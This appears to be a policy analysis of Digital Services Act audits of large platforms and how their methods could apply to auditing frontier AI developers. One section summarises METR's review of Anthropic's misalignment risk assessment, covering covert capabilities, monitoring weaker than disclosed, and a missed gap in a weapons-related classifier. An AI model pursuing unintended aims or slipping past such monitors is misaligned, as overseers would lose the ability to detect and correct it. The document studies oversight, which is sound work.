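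| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's own safety tests and check that the model it examined is the one in use.

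The levels are useful, but assigning a single level to a whole company could mislead. METR's access at Anthropic looks closest to level 2, but METR was investigating one subject and did not audit the company's security or its safeguards against misuse. In platform audits, Article 5(2) gives auditors rights close to level 3, but an auditor that relies mainly on company documents and small samples works nearer to level 1 or 2. The level should reflect the access the auditor used, because unused rights give readers no extra confidence.

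### Access and testing at an AI developer

An AI law could copy Article 5(2) almost word for word. It should add what an AI auditor is most likely to need, such as versions of the model without safeguards, training logs, records of computing use and minutes of release decisions. It should also require developers to keep these records, or auditors will have the same problem Deloitte had at LinkedIn.

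Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because a stolen model could be dangerous as well as valuable. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team. They also want test environments that stop the developer from watching the tests, because a developer that saw them could train its next model to pass.

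Legislators should make tests of an AI developer's most important safeguards compulsory, even if the paperwork looks perfect, instead of copying the "reasonable doubts" trigger. The auditor should repeat a selection of the developer's safety tests, confirm that it has the same model the developer is using, and make its own attempts to defeat the safeguards. A random sample of ordinary conversations would not be enough, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works. An auditor that gives no assurance on how the model behaves should have to say so beside each affected conclusion, instead of in a general statement at the front of the report.

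Some redactions will be necessary, and METR's table is a good model for handling them. The auditor should list the kinds of evidence the developer removed and state which conclusions depend on that evidence. A regulator should receive the full text, as it does under the Digital Services Act, so that someone other than the auditor and the developer can check whether the redactions were justified.

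## How auditors judge a company's own risk assessment

Most of the Act's duties concern actions a platform takes, such as answering a complaint. Its duties on systemic risk are harder to audit, because the auditor has to judge how well the company has assessed the harm it might cause. A governance audit of a frontier AI developer would largely involve this kind of judgment.

### What Articles 34 and 35 require

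Article 34(1) requires companies to assess systemic risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The Act does not define "critical impact". In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings, partly because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, and TikTok withdrew the rewards from the EU. The DSA Observatory cites the case to show what can happen when a platform overlooks the pre-launch assessment.

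Article 34(2) lists five factors that the company must consider for every risk:

- its recommendation systems and other algorithms
- content moderation
- its terms of service and how it enforces them
- advertising systems
- its use of data

The company must also consider differences between regions and languages, and deliberate manipulation, for example by networks of fake accounts. Article 34(3) requires it to keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

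Article 35(1) requires measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and tailored to the risks the company found. It lists eleven kinds of measure a company may use, from redesigning the service to labelling deepfakes. The company must consider how each measure affects fundamental rights, since a platform could reduce many risks by deleting far more posts.

### The questions auditors have to answer

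Articles 13 and 14 of the European Commission's delegated regulation set out what an auditor must analyse for these two duties. Some questions are about how the company carried out its assessment, and others are about whether it got the answer right. The main ones are as follows.

| Subject | Process | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | How did the company identify them? | Did it identify them appropriately? |
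| Probability and severity | How did it assess each risk? | Was the assessment appropriate? |
| The factors in Article 34(2) | How did it analyse them? | How much do they really influence the risks? |
| New features | How did it decide which ones could have a critical impact? | Did it pick the right ones and assess them properly? |
| Choice of measures | How did it decide which of the listed measures applied? | Was the decision appropriate, including for measures it rejected? |
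| Effect of measures | How does it monitor them? | Are they effective, and do they cover all the risks together? |

The auditor must also check what scientific evidence the company used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor has to judge whether the measures work by comparing how the company dealt with each risk before and after introducing them. The auditor can read the confidential version of the company's assessment and compare it with what other platforms have published.

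Holznagel finds these articles ambiguous. He notes that most of the details concern how the company assessed its risks, which could support the view that an auditor need not judge the substance. He rejects that view because the auditor must assess compliance with the Act itself, which is also why he rejects company-written definitions. The text seems to support him more strongly than he claims, because the Commission followed almost every "how" with a "whether". An auditor who examines only the process would therefore answer only about half of the questions.

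### Mostly process

The DSA Observatory read all 19 first-round audit reports and found that auditors had mostly checked procedures. They checked that the company had a documented process, that it had linked its measures to the risks it identified, and that its paperwork broadly matched the Act's formal requirements.

EY's 2024 audit of YouTube is a typical example. EY inspected YouTube's criteria for scoring the probability and severity of each risk, the thresholds it used and the reasons it gave. Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned any of these, and the wording suggests to him that EY formed no view of its own about the risks. EY did reach one substantive conclusion, that YouTube had appropriately assessed how manipulation affects its risks, but the evidence it cited was the reasoning in YouTube's own risk assessment.

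The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), written with less access than EY had, identifies an important gap in YouTube's risk assessment. YouTube considered whether its design could contribute to behavioural addiction in children, and both the assessment and the audit mention tools for limiting screen time, but the assessment does not describe whether those tools reduce the risk. YouTube could presumably measure how long teenagers watch with and without a reminder to take a break, and its auditor could ask for the result.

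Auditors were just as cautious about pre-launch assessments. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal rules on when a new feature needs an assessment. According to the DSA Observatory, they did not suggest that any particular feature should have been assessed before launch. To do so, they would have had to decide what counts as a critical impact. The recommendations may improve later decisions, but readers still don't know whether the three companies broke the law.

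### What FTI found at X

In its 2024 audit of X, FTI Consulting reached a negative conclusion on Article 34(2) because it could not see that X had considered recommendation systems, content moderation or advertising for each risk. X said it had assessed its use of data in a separate document, but FTI never saw it. FTI also noted that X had not explicitly considered how words and their meanings differ between languages.

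FTI gave the sale of illegal goods as an example. X listed five risks and five controls but did not connect any control to a particular risk. The controls were contact with law enforcement and other outside bodies, and reports of past data. X then halved its risk score without explaining how these controls would achieve that.

FTI objected to how X assessed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI argued that leaving the posts up is itself a risk and that limiting their reach is the control, so X should have assessed both. This criticism is about substance, because X could have documented its reasoning perfectly and still missed the risk of leaving the posts up.

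On Article 35, FTI found that X measured its controls only by how much prohibited content users reported after its systems had missed it. That figure can fall because there is less prohibited content or because users have stopped reporting it. FTI concluded that X could not confirm that its measures reduced risk as intended. FTI also could not verify that X had adapted its algorithms to the risks it had identified.

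FTI's audit has weaknesses of its own. FTI found X compliant with Article 34(1), apart from a missed deadline, and called its approach "logical". A few pages later, it criticised the same risk assessment for reducing risk scores without any material logic. FTI repeated its finding on content moderation almost word for word where it should have discussed X's terms of service. It also graded X separately on most of the measures listed in Article 35, although the Act says only that a company "may" use them.

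FTI also did not estimate how much risk X's policies create. The DSA Observatory describes most of FTI's findings as procedural failures, and warns that even a critical audit can turn a hard social question into a checklist of documents and controls. Still, FTI showed that an auditor can challenge a company's reasoning without doing a full risk assessment of its own.

### The results for 2024 and 2025

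X was the only service to receive a negative conclusion on its risk management in 2024. Auditors withheld conclusions on AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because of Commission investigations. The other 14 services received positive conclusions, with or without comments.

For 2025, the percentages that KPMG published correspond to the following numbers of services:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
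|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks, Article 34(1) | 7 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Consider the listed factors, Article 34(2) | 9 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Mitigate the risks, Article 35(1) | 7 | 10 | 2 | 4 |

The negative conclusions in 2025 all concern services other than X, whose new auditor withheld its conclusions on these duties. A count for 2026 won't be possible until the missing reports are available.

Auditors commented on risk management far more often than on other duties. Of the 19 conclusions they reached on Article 35(1), 7 (37%) were fully positive, compared with 79% across all duties. KPMG attributes the many comments to the broad and subjective interpretation of the risk management articles, and says more guidance is needed.

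Companies' procedures seem to have improved. In 2024, auditors often found no formal process for assessing risks, but by 2025 most companies had one. Auditors then asked for better documentation, especially of how new products affect the risks, and for a clearer link between mitigation measures and measurable controls. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) includes responses to recommendations on both Article 34(1) and Article 34(2), so EY was still recommending changes in its second year.

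None of this shows that the platforms became safer. Even the form of the first-round assessments varied widely. KPMG found that some were very short and others very long. Some companies did not report how likely they thought each risk was.

### Is a review of the process enough?

Auditors have good reasons to concentrate on process. Nobody has a reliable measure of how much YouTube's recommendations affect an election, so an auditor cannot compare YouTube's estimate with a known answer. The auditor can check whether YouTube consulted researchers and whether senior managers saw the results, and another auditor repeating those checks would probably reach the same conclusion. Process failures are also informative, because a company that halves a risk score without giving a reason probably doesn't know how large the risk is.

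The law also gives process reviewers some support. In recital 23, the European Commission distinguishes duties to make an effort from duties to achieve a result, and asks auditors to adapt their methods accordingly. The duty to identify risks "diligently" looks like a duty of effort, so a company could comply and still get the risks wrong. The political argument for reviewing only the process is that if EY decided how much harmful but legal speech YouTube should tolerate, a private accounting firm would be influencing what Europeans can read and watch.

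A company can thoroughly document a risk assessment that is wrong. Suppose a platform rates the probability and severity of each risk from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and takes extra measures if the score is 15 or more. It rates compulsive use by teenagers 5 for severity and 2 for probability, which gives a score of 10, so it takes no extra measures. The auditor confirms that the platform has written criteria, applied them consistently and recorded its reasons. But if the probability should have been 3, the score would have been 15 and the platform would have had to act. An auditor who doesn't assess whether 2 or 3 is right has not examined the most important decision in the assessment.

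The argument about effort is also weaker for Article 35, which requires measures to be effective. A company whose measure is useless has not met that duty, even if it tried hard.

Auditors should therefore start with the company's process and then examine the substance of its assessment. They can do this without recalculating every score. An auditor could choose the three or four most serious risks and look for evidence that the company scored them too low. If the company's competitors all list a risk that it leaves out, the auditor should find out why. For an important safeguard, the auditor could ask for data from before and after the company introduced it or, better still, from an experiment in which only some users had it. Platforms routinely run such experiments on their products.

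### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes risk assessments of its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long section on misalignment, which means that an AI model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic sets out its argument as a series of claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
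- It is very unlikely that they have a severe form of misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed.
- If they did, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic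 had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review, which was not an audit, as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. Even an unused veto is a problem, because the public can't know whether a company has blocked other reviews. The Digital Services Act gives platforms no such veto.

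#### Which grade would it get?

Under Article 8 of the delegated regulation, an auditor needs reasonable assurance to give any grade, positive or negative. Without it, the auditor has to explain why it could not reach a conclusion. Anthropic's grade would therefore depend on exactly what the law required.

| What the law might require | What METR's reviewers thought | Grade under the platform rules |
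|---|---|---|
| The risk is low | Probably true, but not certain enough | No conclusion |
| The assessment is good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence | It is far from adequate | Negative |
| Safeguards and training keep the risk low | They are not the main reason it is low | No conclusion |

The negative grade is the best supported, because a reviewer can judge a written argument by reading it. An auditor would need logs, interviews and tests to decide whether the safeguards work. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so Anthropic would fail under a law that contained all three requirements.

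Most of the platform auditors would probably have been more lenient. Given a 186-page report with definitions, numbered claims and a list of limitations, they would have graded it "positive with comments" and recommended stronger evidence. But the European Commission allows that grade only if the recommended improvements have no substantive effect on the conclusion. If an assessment has to rule out a danger and cannot do so, the missing evidence directly affects the conclusion.

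#### What the grade would hide

A single grade would leave out the most useful part of METR's review, its explanation of why the risk is low. Two developers could have the same overall risk for different reasons, because the risk is the product of three probabilities: that a model is misaligned, that it is capable of causing a catastrophe if it is misaligned, and that the safeguards fail if both are true.

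| | Misaligned | Capable | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if the next model is certainly capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Developer B | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The numbers are invented, and a more capable model might also get past safeguards more easily. But an auditor who graded only current risk would give both developers the same result, even though Developer A's risk would rise a hundredfold with its next model and Developer B's would only double. Based on METR's reasoning, Anthropic's position seems more like Developer A's, so its risk might not stay low as its models improve.

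A grade would also hide how little a reassuring result may mean. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the developer's methods would miss a high risk half of the time. If the methods always report a low risk correctly, a finding of "low" reduces that chance only from 10% to about 5%, even if the developer followed its methods perfectly and recorded every step.

### Auditing an AI developer's risk assessment

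An AI law should require auditors to answer the substantive questions, at least for risks that could cause a catastrophe. The auditor should write down its own rough estimate of each risk before seeing the developer's, because people tend to stay close to a number they have already read. The auditor should then explain any large difference. Its estimate may be no better than the developer's, but readers would at least learn where the two disagree.

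The auditor should give separate conclusions on the quality of the assessment, the level of risk and the effectiveness of the safeguards. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough, the auditor should say so and name the test results that would make its conclusion out of date. The developer would then need a new assessment as soon as a model produced those results, without waiting for the next yearly audit.

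Direct checks of safeguards matter for the risk assessment too. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and disclosing it led to a worse rating for that risk. An auditor who had only read about the filter would probably also have missed the gap.

"Critical impact" is too vague a trigger for assessments before a launch. An AI law should list the events that require an assessment, such as the first internal use of a more capable model, its public release, or the removal of an important safeguard. The auditor should list every such event during the year and state whether the developer completed an assessment beforehand. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search did not resolve that question, but it may be the most important question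 in an AI developer's audit.

Developers should also be able to correct a weak assessment during an audit, but the public should still be able to see what was wrong with the first version. In May, METR (2026) found that another part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, on the automation of research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. An AI law could require auditors to do the same.

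## What positive, negative and missing opinions mean

In 2025, auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties in the same reports were negative. The EU's grading rules make a negative overall opinion almost unavoidable, and they give little guidance on how to grade a company when its auditor reaches no conclusion on some of its duties.

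### The grading rules

Article 8 of the European Commission's delegated regulation gives auditors three grades for each duty:

- **Positive**: the company complied.
- **Positive with comments**: the company complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that would not change the conclusion.
- **Negative**: the company did not comply.

Without reasonable assurance, the auditor gives no grade and explains why, which accountants call a disclaimer.

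The auditor then combines the conclusions into an overall opinion. The opinion is positive if every conclusion is positive, positive with comments if some conclusions have comments but none are negative, and negative if any conclusion is negative. Each code of conduct gets its own opinion, so a company can get a positive opinion on its legal duties and a negative one on a code. KPMG reports that in 2025 YouTube got a negative opinion on the hate speech code, while LinkedIn and Snapchat got positive opinions with comments.

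The rules give every duty the same weight. A company that fails to name a point of contact gets the same overall opinion as one that does nothing about risks to elections. A breach that lasted only part of the year can also lead to a negative conclusion, though the auditor must record in the report that the company complied the rest of the time. Some auditors soften this with extra grades, such as "positive with comments but remediated during audit period", which KPMG found. That seems too generous, because under recital 16 comments should not concern compliance itself.

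### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed

Some reports use the accounting profession's terms alongside the official grades. Accountants distinguish between a serious but limited problem and one that undermines the whole subject of the audit, a distinction missing from the Act's grades.

| Accounting term | What the auditor means | Nearest grade under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | There is no material problem | Positive, or positive with comments |
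| Qualified, or "except for" | There is a material problem, but a limited one | Negative |
| Adverse | A material problem undermines the whole | Negative |
| Disclaimer | There is too little evidence to conclude | No grade, with reasons |

Auditors can also qualify an opinion because of a limited gap in the evidence, without having found a breach.

Companies can use the accounting terms to make an audit result sound better. Meta announced that its 2024 audit contained no "adverse" conclusions, only five "except for" findings across Facebook and Instagram. Under the Act, "except for" findings would normally be negative conclusions.

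Meta has a point, because none of its five negative conclusions sounds alarming, though a reader who knew only the number might imagine something much worse. Until February 2024, Facebook Dating users could not turn off recommendations based on their activity. Meta's public ad library did not properly explain why Meta had taken down some ads. The other three were about missing details in Meta's transparency reports.

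Meta's claim of over 90% full compliance covers only the 54 provisions on which EY reached a conclusion. EY reached no conclusion on another 14 because the Commission was investigating them. If each of the five findings concerns a different provision, Meta got a clean result on 49 provisions, which is 91% of the 54 but only 72% of all 68.

### Why almost every company fails

Suppose a company has 50 duties and a 6% chance of a negative conclusion on each, independent of the others. It avoids a negative overall opinion only if none of the 50 conclusions is negative, which has a probability of 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. About 95% of such companies would therefore receive a negative overall opinion.

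| Chance of a negative conclusion on each duty | Companies with a negative overall opinion |
|---|---|
| 11% | 99.7% |
| 6% | 95.5% |
| 3% | 78% |
| 1% | 39% |

If the conclusions were independent, the chance of a negative conclusion on each duty would have to fall to about 1.4% before half of the companies passed. In reality, a company with poor records tends to fail several duties at once, so the negatives are concentrated in fewer companies than this calculation assumes.

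The overall opinion therefore hardly changes when compliance improves. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of conclusions on individual duties that were negative fell from 11% to 6%, but the share of overall opinions that were negative fell only from 84% to 83%.

### The results for 2024 and 2025

These percentages come from KPMG, whose benchmark studies include its own audits of Amazon and TikTok. As an auditor, KPMG has an interest in showing that audits lead to better compliance. Anyone can check its counts against the published reports, but KPMG decided how to classify the unclear cases.

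Its percentages correspond to these numbers of services:

| Overall opinion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 1 (Stripchat) |
| Positive with comments | 1 (Wikipedia) | 1 (Snapchat) |
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| No opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook and Instagram) |

The 2026 round is still too incomplete for a third column.

*From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff in the firm's Dutch magazine, Compact, gives a different figure for 2024. It counts adverse and qualified opinions together and reports a negative result for 18 of 19 services. The two extra services are probably the ones that KPMG later classified as having no opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that every service except Wikipedia had at least one negative conclusion. Under Article 8, all 18 should therefore have received a negative overall opinion, including the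 two whose auditors gave no overall opinion.

KPMG inferred the two best overall results of 2025, for Stripchat and Snapchat, from the grades on individual duties, because neither report explicitly stated an overall opinion.

#### What the shares by duty leave out

| Conclusions on single duties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

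Each column adds up to 100%, although auditors reached no conclusion on many duties in both years. The shares must therefore exclude those duties, so an auditor can lower the negative share by withholding a conclusion. In 2024, FTI Consulting's negative conclusions on X's risk management counted toward the negative share. In 2025, BDO reached no conclusion on the same duties, so they no longer counted, even though no one had found that X had improved.

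Some of the improvement is probably real. According to Compact, the final audit rules appeared only during the first audited period, and many companies had little experience with the kind of controls auditors look for. They had more time to prepare for the second audit. But the 2025 figures also include four services that were not audited in 2024, including Stripchat, which had a perfect score.

The average also hides duties on which companies did much worse:

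| Duty | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what the platform decided about their report, and how to challenge it | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with official recognition for spotting illegal content | 0% | 23% |
| Handle reports of illegal content diligently and on time | 36% | 14% |
| Give users specific reasons for restricting their content | 26% | 5% |
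| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |

KPMG included services without a conclusion when it calculated the 2025 figures in this table, but excluded them from its overall shares. The 43% in the first row is 9 of 21 platforms. Four of the 21 had no conclusion on that duty, so if they were excluded, as in the 6% average, the figure would be 9 of 17, or 53%.

#### Wikipedia and Stripchat

Wikipedia went from the best result in 2024 to the worst in 2025, when 23% of its grades were negative. Holistic AI audited it in both years.

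Part of the reversal may come from how KPMG counted. Most auditors grade each paragraph of the law separately, but the auditors of Wikipedia and Stripchat gave one grade per article, and KPMG applied that grade to every paragraph in the article. Suppose a platform must comply with ten articles of five paragraphs each, and breaches one paragraph in each of three articles. An auditor who grades each paragraph gives 3 negative grades out of 50, or 6%. If an auditor grades whole articles and gives those three a negative grade, KPMG counts 15 negative grades out of 50, or 30%.

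This method can exaggerate the number of failures, but it cannot create one where the auditor found none, so Holistic AI must have found new breaches at Wikipedia or judged old ones more severely. Its first audit had been fairly lenient. *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"*, an article by Bri, HaeB and colleagues in a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reports that the auditor found that the terms of use were not available in every official EU language. The auditor called this "non-material non-compliance", and Wikipedia passed.

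The same method can hide failures in Stripchat's case. An auditor who thinks a company has broadly complied with an article may grade the whole article positive despite a small breach in one paragraph, and KPMG then counts every paragraph as positive. Stripchat's 100% is therefore not strictly comparable with the next best service's 97%, and Wikipedia's 23% may not be comparable with any other service's figure.

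### Why auditors reach no conclusion

Auditors sometimes issue a disclaimer instead of a conclusion because they cannot get enough evidence. For this reason, Zalando was among the services with the highest share of missing conclusions in 2025. Such disclaimers are useful because readers learn from them that the company could not demonstrate its compliance.

In other cases, nothing triggered the duty during the year, and auditors disagree on how to grade this. In the first round, for example, platforms had to cooperate with official bodies for settling disputes with users, but the Commission had not yet published its list of those bodies. KPMG found that Zalando's auditor disclaimed a conclusion, while others either left the duty out of the audit or gave it a positive grade.

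BDO tested only the design of X's procedures for 14 provisions, because X reported no relevant events between August 2024 and June 2025. One of them is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It is hard to believe that a social network of that size had no such users, unless X defines "frequently" very narrowly. BDO still lists all 14 provisions in its table of conclusions beside those it tested fully.

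The most controversial gaps are the ones that auditors leave because the Commission is investigating.

#### The European Contact Group's advice

EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to the European Contact Group, an industry association of large audit firms. According to the DSA Observatory, the group's position paper on the audits advises auditors, in many cases, to give no conclusion on a duty while the Commission is investigating the platform's compliance with it.

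EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions at Facebook in 2024, including those on reporting illegal content, handling complaints, protecting minors and managing systemic risks. KPMG gave none on six at TikTok. KPMG also found that the reports on 9 of the 19 services each had several disclaimers. It counted only seven services under formal investigation, so at least two of the nine must have had disclaimers for reasons other than an investigation.

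The auditors' official reason is that the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. BDO wrote that it could not identify all the risks or design adequate tests because it had not obtained enough documentation of the reasons for the Commission's proceedings against X, or of the criteria behind them.

The DSA Observatory suspects that the motive is fear of liability. In its report, BDO accepts no responsibility to anyone but X, as far as the law permits. This is only weak evidence that such fear explains why BDO left those gaps, because auditors routinely include such clauses.

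#### Holznagel's objections

Holznagel calls the gaps illegitimate. Article 37 requires an audit of every duty and contains no exception for duties under investigation. He considers three possible defences and rejects each of them:

- **Sensitive information.** The Act lets a company remove confidential passages from the public report, but the auditor must still do the work.
- **Lack of cooperation.** An auditor might have an excuse if the platform withheld evidence because of the investigation. But EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully.
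- **Self-incrimination.** Companies have only a limited right not to incriminate themselves. At most it would restrict the use of an audit to impose fines, and would not prevent the audit itself.

The auditors did not raise any of these defences themselves. A better one is Article 8(8) of the delegated regulation, which covers cases where an auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance. But that rule is meant for an auditor who has looked for evidence and found too little, so it is a weak justification for skipping the tests, particularly as the company must give its auditor all the data the audit needs.

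Because the Commission may have evidence that the auditor hasn't seen, an investigation is a reason for caution about positive conclusions, but rarely about negative ones. Suppose an auditor samples complaints at a platform and finds that it answered a third of them months late. The Commission's evidence is unlikely to change that finding. If the auditor had found no late answers, unseen evidence could well prove it wrong.

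FTI Consulting's 2024 audit of X showed that an auditor can reach conclusions on a matter the Commission is investigating. During the audited period, the Commission opened proceedings over X's risk management, and FTI reached negative conclusions on it anyway. The Commission could still disagree, but readers learned what an auditor with inside access thought was wrong with X's risk management.

The missing conclusions often concern the most important duties. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) covers researchers' access to data at both companies, and how Meta lets users report illegal content and challenge its decisions. EY had given no conclusion on any of these subjects at Facebook in the first round. Investigations can also take years. The Commission had not decided its case on X's risk management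 after two years, and the DSA Observatory warns that appeals could prolong such gaps further.

### The same gap, two different opinions

The regulation does not specify which overall opinion a company should get if none of its conclusions are negative but some are missing. In 2025, auditors handled such cases in two ways.

BDO gave X a negative overall opinion, which it labelled "Negative (Qualified)", although it had reached no negative conclusion on any duty. BDO said the opinion would have been positive with comments if the Commission had not been investigating ten provisions. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. KPMG attributes both decisions to the number of ongoing investigations.

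BDO's choice is hard to reconcile with Article 8, which requires at least one negative conclusion for a negative opinion. Read literally, the article would even allow X a "positive with comments" opinion, which requires only one conclusion with comments and no negative ones, but that would be absurd for a company whose auditor had not assessed its risk management. The most sensible result would have been no overall opinion, with an explanation.

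An auditor can also be wrong to withhold the overall opinion. Facebook and Instagram each received at least one negative conclusion in 2024, which is enough for a negative overall opinion no matter how many other conclusions are missing. Yet KPMG lists both among the services that received a disclaimer or no opinion.

The overall opinions for 2025 do not show whether X did better or worse than Facebook. X's negative opinion makes it look worse, but that opinion reflects what BDO could not assess. BDO reached no conclusion on 10 of the 75 provisions it lists for X, so even if all its other grades were right, X could have breached anywhere from none to 13% of the 75.

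### Grades for an AI developer

An AI law should require a separate grade for each promise in a developer's safety framework and each duty in the law. It should also define how finely auditors must divide these promises and duties. For example, "Test every new model for biological and cyber risks before release" contains at least two promises, and a developer that keeps only one of them should not get a single grade for both.

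Legislators should not copy the rule that one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A developer that published a report a week late would get the same result as one that released a dangerous model without testing it. If legislators want a headline grade, they could base it on a short list of critical duties, such as testing before release and protecting the model from theft. With five critical duties and a 6% chance of failing each, about 27% of developers would fail (1 − 0.94⁵), instead of 95%. The grade would then help readers tell developers apart, and they could still look up the lesser failures.

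Every summary should include the number of missing conclusions and the reason for each. "45 of 50 promises kept, 2 broken, 3 not assessed" is harder to misread than "96% compliant". A developer could truthfully claim the latter from the same results by leaving out the three promises that were not assessed.

The law also needs a clear rule for audits during an investigation. Suppose criminals use a model in a large cyberattack, and a regulator starts to investigate the company's safeguards. If the auditor followed the European Contact Group's advice, it might give no conclusion on those safeguards for several years, just when the public most needed one. Because there are so few frontier developers, one or two investigations could also leave much of the industry without a complete audit.

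The auditor should carry out all its usual tests and publish the results. If they show a breach, it should reach a negative conclusion without waiting for the regulator. If they show none, it could withhold a positive conclusion, but it should describe what it tested and what evidence it still lacks. The regulator could share relevant evidence with the auditor in confidence, or order it to delay publishing passages that would harm the investigation.

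Auditors would be more willing to give an opinion if the law protected them from lawsuits over conclusions they reached carefully and in good faith, even if the regulator later disagreed. They should remain liable for negligence, so that the protection doesn't cover auditors who did little checking.

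## What happens after the report

An auditor can recommend changes but cannot order them. Under Article 37(6) of the Act, a company whose audit opinion is less than fully positive must adopt an audit implementation report within a month of receiving the auditor's recommendations. The report must set out what the company will do about them. The company may decline a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to correct breaches.

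### The company's reply

A company has one month to publish its reply to the audit, called an implementation report, but that deadline doesn't cover fixing the problems, and nobody has to check the reply before it appears. BDO's *DSA Audit Report* (2025) on X states that the firm applied no audit procedures to X's implementation report and gives no assurance on it. The next year's auditor has to examine how the company responded, so a promise can go unchecked for most of a year.

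Three documents trace one small repair at X. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024) found that X published contact details for EU users but made them hard to find. X agreed to make the page easier to reach, and in 2025 BDO reached a favourable conclusion. However, FTI had already graded this duty "positive with comments", so X might have passed again without changing anything.

Some companies fix problems before the report is finished. X added an option not based on profiling to its "Conversations" recommendation system too late for FTI Consulting to test it properly. According to KPMG, 22% of services received a negative conclusion in 2024 on the duty to offer such an option, and none did the next year.

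Pornhub's refusal to verify every visitor's age is the clearest example of a company resisting its auditor's findings. Scott and Jahangir report that it has received a second negative audit conclusion in a row. That conclusion has no automatic consequence, so Pornhub can keep explaining its refusal until the Commission decides its case.

A company has much less freedom once the Commission has found a breach of its systemic risk duties. Under Article 75, it must submit an action plan, which the Commission can reject. The plan must include independent audits of the corrective measures and name the auditors. After the Commission fined the marketplace Temu in May 2026, Temu proposed five steps, including a risk analysis specific to its service and "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures work. *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026)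 reports that the Commission accepted the plan in October and gave Temu four months for an interim assessment. If Temu fails to comply, the Commission can impose further financial penalties.

### Publication and redaction

Article 42(4) requires the company to send the audit report and its reply to the Commission and the national coordinator. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company must publish both documents, together with its risk assessment and a description of its mitigation measures. The company's answer therefore appears alongside the criticism, but the auditor has no formal chance to respond to it. Companies tend to use most of the three months. X dates its second audit report to 1 September 2025, and the DSA Observatory says that round was published in late November.

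Under Article 42(5), the company can remove information from the public version if it is confidential, would expose significant security weaknesses in the service, could undermine public security, or could harm users. It must send the authorities the complete version and its reasons for the removals.

Sending the Commission the complete report is a safeguard only if the auditor included the information in it. The official template asks for documents that prove the auditor's expertise. FTI Consulting did not attach them, because the report might circulate without limit, and invited interested parties to ask for the details in writing. The complete version sent to the Commission presumably lacked these documents too.

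### Did the audits foresee the Commission's decisions?

If audits work, auditors should find many of the breaches that the Commission later punishes. By early December 2026, the Commission had imposed three fines under the Act. It had also accepted commitments from Meta on reporting illegal content and handling complaints (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026). The table compares these decisions with the auditors' earlier conclusions about the same duties.

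| Decision | Duty | Auditor's conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, €120 million, December 2025 | Avoid deceptive design, Article 25(1) | FTI Consulting, 2024: too few controls | Partial hit |
| X, same fine | Keep a searchable public archive of advertisements, Article 39 | FTI Consulting, 2024: compliant | Miss |
| X, same fine | Give researchers access to public data, Article 40(12) | FTI Consulting, 2024: compliant | Miss |
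| Temu, €200 million, May 2026 | Assess systemic risks, Article 34 | No audit report by December 2025 | Not tested |
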